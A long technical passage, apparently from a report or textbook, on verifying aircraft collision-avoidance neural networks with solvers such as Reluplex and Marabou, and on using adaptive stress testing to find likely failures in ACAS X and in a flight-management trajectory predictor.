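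The best-known tool of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks is Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. Marabou is its successor. Both exploit the simplicity of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x). A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula.

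The two-neuron runway network from the first section shows the procedure. It computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and outputs d = h₁ + v·h₂. Suppose a tester wants to prove that the output is negative whenever the aircraft is between 1 and 5 metres left of the centreline.

1. The tester asks for the opposite: an x between −5 and −1 for which d is zero or more. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds.
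2. The solver works out the range of values that can reach each neuron. The first receives between −5 and −1, so it is always inactive. The second receives between 1 and 5, so it is always active. The network has become d = −v·x.
3. The solver looks for a solution to what is now a linear problem. With the faulty weight v = +1, x = −1 gives d = 1, which is a counterexample. With the correct weight v = −1, d equals x and cannot rise above −1. No solution exists, so the property is proved for every position in the range, including all those between any grid points.
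4. If the ranges leave a neuron undecided, the solver splits the problem in two. Had x been allowed to run from −5 to 5, it would have tried x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. A solution in either branch is a counterexample, but a proof requires both branches to fail.

Each neuron in a network can be active or inactive, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking nearly all of them. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into separate active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible ranges of other neurons' values, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved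 every one within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of four general-purpose solvers solved more than two.

### What the proofs covered

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that express what the networks ought to do.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
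| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties that each require a particular advisory in one region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
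| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The third property covers the region that the grid skipped. Reluplex needed about 11 minutes per network to prove it, for infinitely many inputs.

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 counterexamples in the second row acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong in this case, and the solver could not detect that because it only checks whether a network satisfies a property as written.

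A formal property can easily miss cases that its description in words includes. The approaching-intruder property, for example, is described as concerning an intruder "moving towards the ownship", but its formula requires a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, or 177.6 degrees. Headings run from −180 to 180 degrees, so the proof does not cover an intruder at −179 degrees, even though it is as close to head-on as one at 179 degrees.

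Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness at five arbitrary input points, asking whether the advisory could change if each input value moved by at most δ. At three points it could not change, even for δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried. At the other two, it could change for δ = 0.05 but not for 0.025.

### A Boeing network with no table behind it

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of good advice, whereas Boeing trained a collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning. In simulation, Boeing rewarded the network for returning to its route and penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second. It had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft before Cong Liu, Denis Osipychev and Cofer analysed it with Marabou in 2023.

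The analysts had no table to compare against, so they needed a property that a solver could check. They chose the moment when the intruder is exactly at the minimum distance and asked whether it would be closer one second later. For two aircraft at equal speed, this reduces to comparing angles. Suppose the intruder is off to the right and its course points 1 degree to the left of the ownship's, so that the two are slowly converging. The ownship must then turn left by at least 1 degree in that second to stop the distance from shrinking. If the courses differ by more than 3 degrees, the turn limit determines the outcome whatever the network does, so the analysts looked only at smaller differences, where a violation was avoidable.

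The analysts found avoidable violations at every intruder bearing they sampled. Cofer singles out a case in which the ownship does not turn away from an incoming intruder already at the minimum distance, probably because training encounters rarely reached that state. The analysts also posed six standard encounters, such as a head-on approach and an overtaking intruder, and the network behaved as they expected in only one. When both aircraft flew side by side in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, it always turned away.

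These results do not show that the aircraft would collide. Passing within 2,000 metres is a loss of separation, and the network might still correct it over the next few seconds. Marabou also accepted only linear constraints, but some of the network's inputs are related by a sine, so the analysts had to fix one angle in each query to keep the inputs consistent. Otherwise, the solver could return counterexamples that no pair of aircraft could produce.

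### From one answer to an advisory

All of these proofs cover one pass through one network, but ACAS Xu does more than that before it issues an advisory. Because its sensors are imperfect, it represents the situation by several weighted samples, then looks up and adds the scores for each. Julian and colleagues also describe later adjustments to the scores, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early.

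A property that holds for every input can fail when scores are added across inputs. In Reluplex's version of the networks, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of dead ahead, and the scores are as follows.

| | Turn left | Clear of conflict | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly left | 9 | 2 | 1 |
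| Intruder slightly right | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 5 |

At each position the best advisory is a turn, so the property "never clear of conflict" holds. But "clear of conflict" has the best average score. The numbers are invented, and the real networks may never behave this way, but a proof about the networks alone cannot rule it out. A tester would have to check the item with its averaging included.

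### From one advisory to a collision

A sound advisory is still only one of dozens in an encounter. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verification. A property such as "advise a turn" does not specify which way to turn, or for how long. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, came closer to the real aim by tying the check to regions where an advisory is safe, but a full check has to follow the aircraft through the whole encounter.

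In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer checked whole encounters for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. They divided the possible encounters into 74 million cells. For each cell, a solver found every advisory the network might give, and those advisories determined which cells the aircraft could enter next. If no chain of cells ends in a collision, the system is safe. The method can allow for pilot delay, sensor error and inexact turns. However, it also includes chains that no real flight could follow, so a chain that reaches a collision may be a false alarm. They proved safety for an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185, which took 227 hours of processor time.

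Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked in the opposite direction, analyzing the ACAS Xu networks themselves over their full range of speeds. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Their method has four steps.

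1. Divide all possible near collisions into small boxes by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid state, and keep the ones where it really would have issued the advisory in question.
4. Repeat, second by second. If no earlier states remain, the system can't reach that collision. If the aircraft get back to more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, then an ordinary encounter leads to it.

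Rounding slightly alters the system, so a collision found this way might not occur with the original networks. Bak and Tran replayed each one with those networks. If the collision did not recur, they halved the rounding steps and tried again.

The first confirmed collisions usually appeared in less than a minute. In the most troubling one, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and the intruder came up from behind at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots). If neither had turned, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, with the intruder on the right. Instead, the system advised a weak right turn when they were 54,540 feet apart and repeated it almost every second. The ownship turned nearly 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the two ended 254 feet apart.

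None of the ten Reluplex properties applies at any point in that encounter. The intruder is never straight ahead, the ownship is never fast, and the headings are never close to opposite. The networks could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still cause this collision.

Another counterexample involves the same wrap-around that left a gap in the head-on property. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the network's bearing input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, the opposite end of its range, although the intruder's actual direction has barely changed. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

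Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the number of encounters that earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 near collisions on average. With one aircraft climbing or descending relative to the other, the average was 0.07, or one near collision in about 21 million simulations. The random search also found only the easier cases, in which the ownship flew at 452 feet per second at most, whereas the backward method found a near collision at 964.

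The practical importance of these collisions is less certain. Many involve a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder, and uniform random sampling does not reflect how often such pairs meet. Bak and Tran also do not report replaying the encounters with the original table, which might have advised the same turns. They did establish that the prototype can create a collision under ideal conditions, which an average risk over millions of encounters would not reveal.

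The method can also prove that no collision is reachable. It did so in 32 minutes with the ownship's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. At the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, the proof took one minute on a large server, but it did not include their allowance for delay and sensor error. Both proofs apply to the system with rounded states, not to the original networks. A manufacturer could make such a proof apply to its product by building in the rounding, similar to the cruise adviser's input quantisation, but the advice would be slightly worse.

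Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring result with the same networks in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*. They verified the five same-altitude networks together with the logic that switches between them, and guaranteed safety in every scenario they proposed. This is compatible with Bak and Tran's finding because the guarantee covers only those scenarios, each of which allowed limited uncertainty in the starting positions, while Bak and Tran searched the full operating range. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) have since proposed the whole-encounter problem as a shared benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*.

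### Proofs in real numbers, flights in rounded ones

Mathematically, a solver such as Reluplex reasons about exact real numbers, but computers round. This weakens a proof in two places.

Reluplex may introduce rounding errors because Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers; exact arithmetic would have made the solver at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this raises confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick way to check a claim that none exists.

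The flight computer also rounds, so its scores can differ from those on the developers' computer even if both store exactly the same weights. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A processor that adds up a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get a slightly different score, and where two scores are nearly equal the advisory may change. One remedy is to prove that the best advisory beats every other by more than 2r, where r is the most that rounding can shift any score. Rounding then cannot change which advisory ranks first.

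The backward method avoids part of the problem because it runs the network on each rounded state. If the test computer reproduces the flight processor's arithmetic exactly, the aircraft will get the same answers, but the geometry around the network still relies on floating-point calculation.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and solvers slow down as networks grow. Enumerating rounded inputs works for networks of any size or design but, like the cruise adviser's grid, only when there are few inputs. Image networks are hard for both methods because they are large and have many inputs.

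Network size alone does not determine whether verification will finish. In the robustness tests, the same solver took between one second and four hours on the same network, depending on the starting point and δ. The property it could not settle on a single network covered that network's entire input range, while the approaching-intruder property, which it proved 42 times, covered about one 40-millionth of that range. Solvers have improved since 2017, and their developers use the ACAS Xu networks as a competition benchmark, but a result on one network and region is weak evidence about another. In 2026 an applicant would still have to show that a tool finishes on the actual network, for the actual property, over the whole ODD. Cofer thought in 2023 that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for critical functions.

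ACAS X itself, now an international standard, does not depend on the outcome, because its decision logic still comes from dynamic programming (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Testers have used adaptive stress testing to search that table-based logic for likely failures.

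## Searching for likely failures in collision-avoidance and flight-management software

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequences of disturbances that make a simulated system fail. Researchers developed it on systems like the two in this section: a prototype of ACAS X for large aircraft, which takes its advice from a table of scores, and a flight management system's program for predicting the aircraft's path. Neither is a neural network, but AST treats the system as a black box. It needs no access to the code, table or weights inside, so it works the same way whether or not the component is learned. Researchers have since used it on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera.

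Solvers such as Reluplex need a network's weights, and the methods that check whole encounters need equations for how the aircraft move. Adaptive stress testing (AST) needs only a simulator that can run forward. Unlike those methods, it cannot prove that no failure exists, because its search may miss one.

### Rewarding likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that advances in steps and contains the system under test and its surroundings, including random disturbances such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. An ordinary simulation draws each disturbance at random, but in adaptive stress testing a search algorithm chooses it, and a probability model is used to calculate how likely it would have been to occur by chance. The tester defines the failure event, for example two aircraft coming too close.

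Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. AST therefore looks for the failure path with the highest value of

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T),

where s is the situation at each step and x the disturbance. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the search can add up log p(x | s) step by step and still rank the paths in the same order. Here are two invented failure paths of three steps each:

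| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| Path B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.048 | −3.04 |

The search prefers path B, which is almost ten times as likely, even though path A contains the likeliest single step.

If the reward consisted of logarithms alone, the search would learn to avoid failures. A third path with a probability of 0.9 at every step scores −0.32, better than either failure, because nothing unusual happens on it. Lee and colleagues therefore add a term at the end of the path. They add a fixed bonus, which may be zero, if the path ends in failure. Otherwise they subtract the miss distance d, a measure of how close the path came to failure. If the aircraft on the third path pass 800 feet apart, its total drops to −800.32. The miss distance also guides the search toward promising disturbances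 before it has found any failure, since an 800-foot miss scores better than a 3,000-foot one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead uses a large constant penalty for ending without a failure and a separate, optional distance term for guidance.

Koren and colleagues also argue that the most likely failure is useful as a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely. This holds for individual failure paths if the search has found the most likely one, though they acknowledge that the search can settle on a local optimum. The bound does not limit the total risk. A million failure paths, each with a probability of one in a billion, would together give a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, and estimating that total requires a different kind of sampling.

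### Building a tree of disturbances

Even if only ten disturbances are possible each second, a 40-second encounter has 10⁴⁰ possible futures. Lee and colleagues explore them with Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement learning method also used to play Go. The method runs the simulation thousands of times and builds a tree of the choices it has tried.

1. From the starting situation, the search follows branches already in the tree. At each point it picks the disturbance with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n), where Q is the average reward that followed this disturbance in earlier runs, N the number of visits to the point, n the number of times the search has tried the disturbance there, and c a constant.
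2. From time to time it adds a new disturbance instead. The number of different disturbances at a point may grow only as k·N^α. With the study's settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the search has tried about 25 after 100 visits, so it returns to each often enough to judge it.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds it and completes the run with random disturbances, drawn as often as they would naturally occur.
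4. It adds up the rewards, updates the averages along the path and remembers the best path so far.

The square-root term keeps the search from settling on one disturbance too early. Suppose the search has visited a point 100 times, and one disturbance there has averaged −60 over 40 tries while another has averaged −90 over five. With c = 100, as in the collision-avoidance study, the term adds 34 to the first average and 96 to the second, for totals of −26 and +6. The search tries the second disturbance next, despite its worse average, because five tries are too few to judge it reliably.

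To explore a second branch, the search has to return to an earlier situation, but many simulators can't save and restore one. The FAA had also supplied the ACAS X prototype as compiled software whose internal memory was hidden. Lee and colleagues solved this with seeds, which are numbers used to start a pseudorandom generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of values. At each step, the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance. To return to a situation, the search restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there. Each failure can be recorded as a short list of seeds, so anyone with the same simulator and software can reproduce it exactly.

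Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If seed 41 makes the other aircraft turn and almost causes a collision, the search can't adjust the seed to make the turn slightly tighter and has to keep trying other seeds. AdaStress, an AST toolbox released under a NASA open-source licence, also offers a "gray-box" interface, which lets the solver sample the random variables itself and pass their values to the simulator, according to the documentation hosted by JuliaHub.

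### Near collisions with ACAS X

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) presented the first application of the method, to a prototype of ACAS X. The 2018 paper gives fuller results for ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large aircraft. ACAS Xa advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, whereas the networks in the previous section advised turns. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

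In each simulated encounter, every aircraft carried the same collision-avoidance software. The researchers drew the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data, favouring situations likely to lead to a near collision. For three-aircraft encounters, they placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all due to meet at its centre after about 40 seconds. The search then chose how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory.

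The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. If it is in feet, an encounter without a near collision scores −100 or worse before counting any logarithms, because the aircraft in such an encounter stay at least 100 feet apart. One of the failures had a log-likelihood of about −40, so even a very unlikely failure could score higher than an encounter that narrowly avoided one.

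The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulation runs for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each. Given the same computing time on a laptop, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none. The 18 per cent is the search's success rate and does not directly measure risk. When other analysts ran a later ACAS X prototype through almost six million random encounters from the radar-based model, about one in 5,700 ended in a near collision. The study also does not establish that the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe. Lee and colleagues point out that either no near collision was reachable from those starting positions or the search failed to find one.

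Timing caused several of the failures. In one encounter the software issued a climb advisory to the first aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react. The first aircraft was then below the second and climbed towards it. The software reversed the advisory, but the pilot took another few seconds to respond, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. Both aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Lee and colleagues found that most failures had several such causes.

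Other failures involved very tight turns, a pilot who flew against an advisory before obeying it, or an aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The researchers judged these failures to be very rare in operation. Alerting earlier could prevent some of the sudden-manoeuvre cases but would produce more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic, so the designers have to decide which matters more.

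The most useful three-aircraft failure came from how the units coordinate. When the software on one aircraft issues an advisory, it sends a message to the others so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. These messages coordinate each pair of aircraft separately. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages, and the software instructed them all to hold the same vertical rate. The aircraft followed these instructions and converged without gaining any vertical separation. Tests of a single unit or of two aircraft could not have revealed this problem. The ACAS X developers already knew of it, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

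### Where the new system does worse than the old one

A replacement system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one would not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search for such cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other the baseline. The reward rises if the system under test fails and falls if the baseline fails. Where there is no failure, a larger miss distance lowers the reward for the system under test and raises it for the baseline. The reward also depends on the likelihoods of both simulated paths.

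The failure bonus could be zero in ordinary AST, but it has to be large here. Suppose that in one encounter the aircraft miss each other by 600 feet under ACAS X and by 5,000 feet under TCAS, a difference of 4,400 feet. Without a large enough bonus, that encounter would score higher than one with a near collision under ACAS X and a 3,000-foot miss under TCAS.

The 2018 study ran the comparison in both directions and kept the ten best paths from each starting situation.

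| | ACAS X under test, TCAS as baseline | TCAS under test, ACAS X as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations that produced them | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the 39 per cent increase from 28 paths to 39. The last row is probably more informative, because ten paths from the same start may be small variations on one failure. By that count, TCAS had more than twice as many weak spots as ACAS X. Neither ratio measures relative risk, because the search was designed to find failures, but both agree with random simulation, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by between 17 and 54 per cent on three large sets of encounters.

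The individual cases help explain the difference. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then issued stronger advisories in the same directions, which brought them back together. In the TCAS simulation, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft did not come as close.

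TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one nearly head-on encounter, it issued its first advice just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following the advice brought them closer. TCAS then reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again while the pilots were reacting. Following the reversed advice, they crossed a third time and came within the near-collision limits. In the same encounter, ACAS X issued its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it.

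The two simulations in such a comparison diverge once the systems give different advice. The aircraft are then in different situations, and the same seed may produce different pilot manoeuvres, so part of the difference in outcome can come from chance in the pilots' later actions. A tester could check a finding by replaying the encounter many times from the point where the advisories first differ.

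### When the simulator is wrong

AST can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed every advisory perfectly, after exactly five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The search could make a pilot fly awkwardly before responding to an advisory, but could not make the pilot ignore it. Katz and colleagues, in their 2025 review of collision avoidance, recall the 2002 collision over Überlingen, when the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. A search using the ACAS X study's pilot model could not have found that accident.

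A simulator can also produce failures that would hardly ever happen. Real collision-avoidance systems warn pilots about nearby traffic before they issue an advisory, which makes a pilot less likely to climb suddenly into the other aircraft. The study's simulator left out the effect of these warnings, so Lee and colleagues say that the sudden-manoeuvre failures are even rarer than their model predicts. Modelling errors like this do more harm in AST than in random simulation, because the search favours dangerous manoeuvres that the model wrongly treats as likely.

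The probability model can also mislead when disturbances persist. Suppose a sensor error has a probability of 0.1 in any one second. If errors in successive seconds are independent, a ten-second error has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. But if an error, once begun, has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into each following second, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 per cent. An AST search that assumes independence would rank a ten-second error far below failures that are actually much rarer. Lee and colleagues assume independence over time but let the probabilities depend on the current situation, so a tester can correct the problem by including in the situation whether an error is already under way.

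The likelihoods that AST reports also need care because, for continuous quantities, they are densities, not probabilities. Lee and colleagues give 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing encounter and call it an unnormalised measure. Changing the unit of turn rate from degrees to radians per second would multiply the density by about 57 at every step, or by about 10⁷⁰ over 40 steps. Comparisons therefore make sense only within one simulator and between paths of similar length. The density also doesn't show whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions, a doubt Lee and colleagues raise about one of their own examples.

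Better data and flight tests can narrow these gaps. Katz and colleagues report that newer encounter models use nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement. The ACAS Xa developers also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and used the results to update and check their simulation tools. But test crews must keep a safe distance, so flights can check the simulator only in ordinary encounters, not in the near collisions that AST finds. A later nine-month evaluation in real operations led to changes in the traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

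### A flight-management program that receives a whole route

A collision-avoidance system makes a new decision every second, which suits a step-by-step search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) had to adapt the method to a program that makes only one calculation, the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system still in development. The predictor receives the origin and destination airports, the waypoints between them, the winds, the aircraft's weight and a setting that balances fuel cost against arrival time. It returns a detailed path of straight segments and arcs, which the guidance software uses to command the autopilot.

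The failure event was an inconsistency within that path. An arc's length should equal its radius multiplied by the angle it turns through in radians, so a 90-degree turn with a radius of 5 nautical miles should be 7.85 nautical miles long. The researchers counted a failure if the predicted length differed from this product by more than 10 feet. This check is a test oracle that doesn't require knowing the correct route.

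The search built each route one waypoint at a time, choosing seeds that determined the direction and distance to the next waypoint and the wind there. It ran the predictor only once, on the finished route of 12 waypoints, because running it after each addition would have been prohibitively slow and would have tested incomplete flight plans. It then passed the result back to all the choices that had led to it. Halfway through each random completion of a route, the search inserted the best choice found so far, which helped it find failures sooner.

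Moss and colleagues gave no reward until the route was complete. For a route without a failure, the reward was log p − d. For a failure, it was 100 × (log p − d). The miss distance was

d = 100 · ln(10 ft / largest discrepancy),

so a discrepancy of 1 foot gives d = 230, one of 10 feet gives zero, and larger ones give negative values. Once the original method has found a failure, it cares only about likelihood. This version also rewards severity, so the best path is no longer necessarily the most likely failure.

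The multiplication has an odd side effect. Consider three routes, each with a log-likelihood of −50:

| Largest discrepancy | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot (no failure) | 230 | −280 |
| 13.5 feet (slight failure) | −30 | −2,000 |
| 3 nautical miles (severe failure) | −751 | 70,100 |

The slight failure scores worse than the route with no failure because the factor of 100 multiplies a negative number. The search would therefore tend to avoid slight failures, even likely ones. Moss and colleagues warn that this reward may not suit other problems. The drawback mattered less here because most of the failures they found were large.

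They compared the search with three alternatives on routes between San Francisco and Los Angeles, running the predictor 5,000 times for each method. The first alternative drew routes from the navigation database that the developers already used for testing. The second generated random routes. The third was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the results that came closest to failure. It began with waypoints placed unusually close together.

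| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random routes | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 |

The database result shows the risk of testing only with familiar inputs. The largest discrepancy on any database route was about a sixtieth of the limit, so none came close to failing despite the defect. Random routes exposed the defect within 128 runs, so it was not especially rare in this simulator. The developers first needed a wider range of inputs, and AST then found many more examples of the defect.

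The total of 4,394 also does not mean that the software had thousands of defects. Many of the failures occurred when the route listed the same waypoint twice in a row. Only AST found some of the others, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one, they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted arc ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. That case is valuable because a check for duplicate waypoints would have missed it. But many of the remaining failures differ only slightly, and one change might fix most of them.

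Moss and colleagues also report a relative likelihood of 13.1 for the AST failures, compared with 1 for random sampling, which they interpret as about ten times as likely. Their printed formula divides one logarithm by another, but if the logarithms are negative, a higher ratio would mean a less likely failure, so the figure makes more sense as a ratio of probabilities. This figure is weaker evidence than the failure counts.

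The study does not show what an aircraft would have done with a faulty arc. The guidance software might have rejected it, or the autopilot might have flown it. Moss and colleagues say that testers would have to run each failure on the full flight management system, with models of the aircraft and its controls. In 2019 Ritchie Lee and others had already applied AST to a complete flight management system on a simulated aircraft, using sensor noise as the disturbance. Testers could combine the two approaches by first searching the predictor for suspicious routes, which takes little compute, and then flying those routes in the slower simulation.

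### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that rewards likely failures often returns to the same one, and much of the work since 2025 has tried to prevent this, mostly for road vehicles. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into structured samples, to generate sensor errors that cause collisions. The samples rarely cause collisions at first, so the researchers simulate them, retrain the model on those that came closest to a collision, and repeat with a stricter limit until the samples produce collisions or stop improving. The trained model can then generate many different failures, whereas the ACAS X search returned one best path per encounter.

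This approach can still miss rare failures. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a second car could enter a simulated junction from any of several roads. Collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent than the rest and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed failures involving the other roads. Training a separate model for each scenario solved this. An avionics tester could do the same for head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, but only for categories identified in advance.

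*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) questions whether testing the tasks that look hardest is enough. It recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when testers do not know where the failures lie and the hardest tasks expose none. Many of the trajectory predictor's failures, for example, came from two waypoints in nearly the same place, whereas an engineer might have expected trouble from strong winds or sharp turns. A sensible test campaign would therefore reserve some runs for broad sampling and use AST to explore whatever that sampling turns up.

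AST has also spread to other systems. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) reviews its use on autonomous electric ferries and on planners built from large language models, where the search varies the wording of the prompt. It describes a shift from finding any failure to finding diverse and meaningful ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adopts the method for ships and uses co-simulation, in which separate simulators run together as one. Co-simulation would also suit avionics, where different companies supply the sensors, computers and autopilot and may not want to share their code. In aviation, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies AST with deep reinforcement learning to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned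 aircraft that fly beyond the operator's sight.

### Credit towards certification

The developers of the trajectory predictor looked for failures by checking routes from the navigation database, and final certification relied on requirements-based tests under DO-178C. Moss and colleagues propose AST as an additional test during development. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* (2021), Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues examine whether AST could also contribute to the certification evidence. They conclude that it is useful for locating errors in complex airborne software and appears to align with both DO-178C and Overarching Properties, an alternative in which the applicant argues that the product has a few general properties instead of following a prescribed process. These conclusions come from researchers and industry engineers and do not bind regulators.

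The main argument is that the integrated system must be tested because components that behave safely on their own can interact in ways that cause failures, as in the three-aircraft coordination problem. Adaptive stress testing can run on either a component or a complete system, so it could add evidence at the system level, where requirements-based tests of single units provide the least.

AST might earn certification credit under DO-178C by supplying test cases. A failure it finds can become an ordinary test case because the seeds or the resulting inputs reproduce it exactly, but an engineer still has to state the correct result and link the test to a requirement. For instance, the route with two waypoints 486 feet apart could become a robustness test. If no requirement specifies how the predictor should treat such a route, the search has exposed a gap in the requirements that the developers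 can fill before certification.

A manufacturer would probably find it much harder to earn credit for a search that found no failures. Tests on five thousand database routes found none even though the predictor had a defect, and an AST search could likewise miss a defect by using all its runs in the wrong region. Katz and colleagues state that stress tests do not guarantee performance, because they do not cover every scenario. A manufacturer could strengthen the case by planting known faults in the software and reporting how many the search finds, but this would show only that the search can find faults of those kinds.

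AST also cannot replace the rest of the DO-178C evidence. It checks only the failure events that the tester has defined, so the search for inconsistent arcs would have missed a consistent arc that led to the wrong waypoint. It is not designed to exercise every requirement or every branch of the code. For a learned component, the missing code coverage matters little, but the missing link to requirements is still a problem, because a tester who searches only for large errors will not notice that nobody has specified how the component should behave at dusk.

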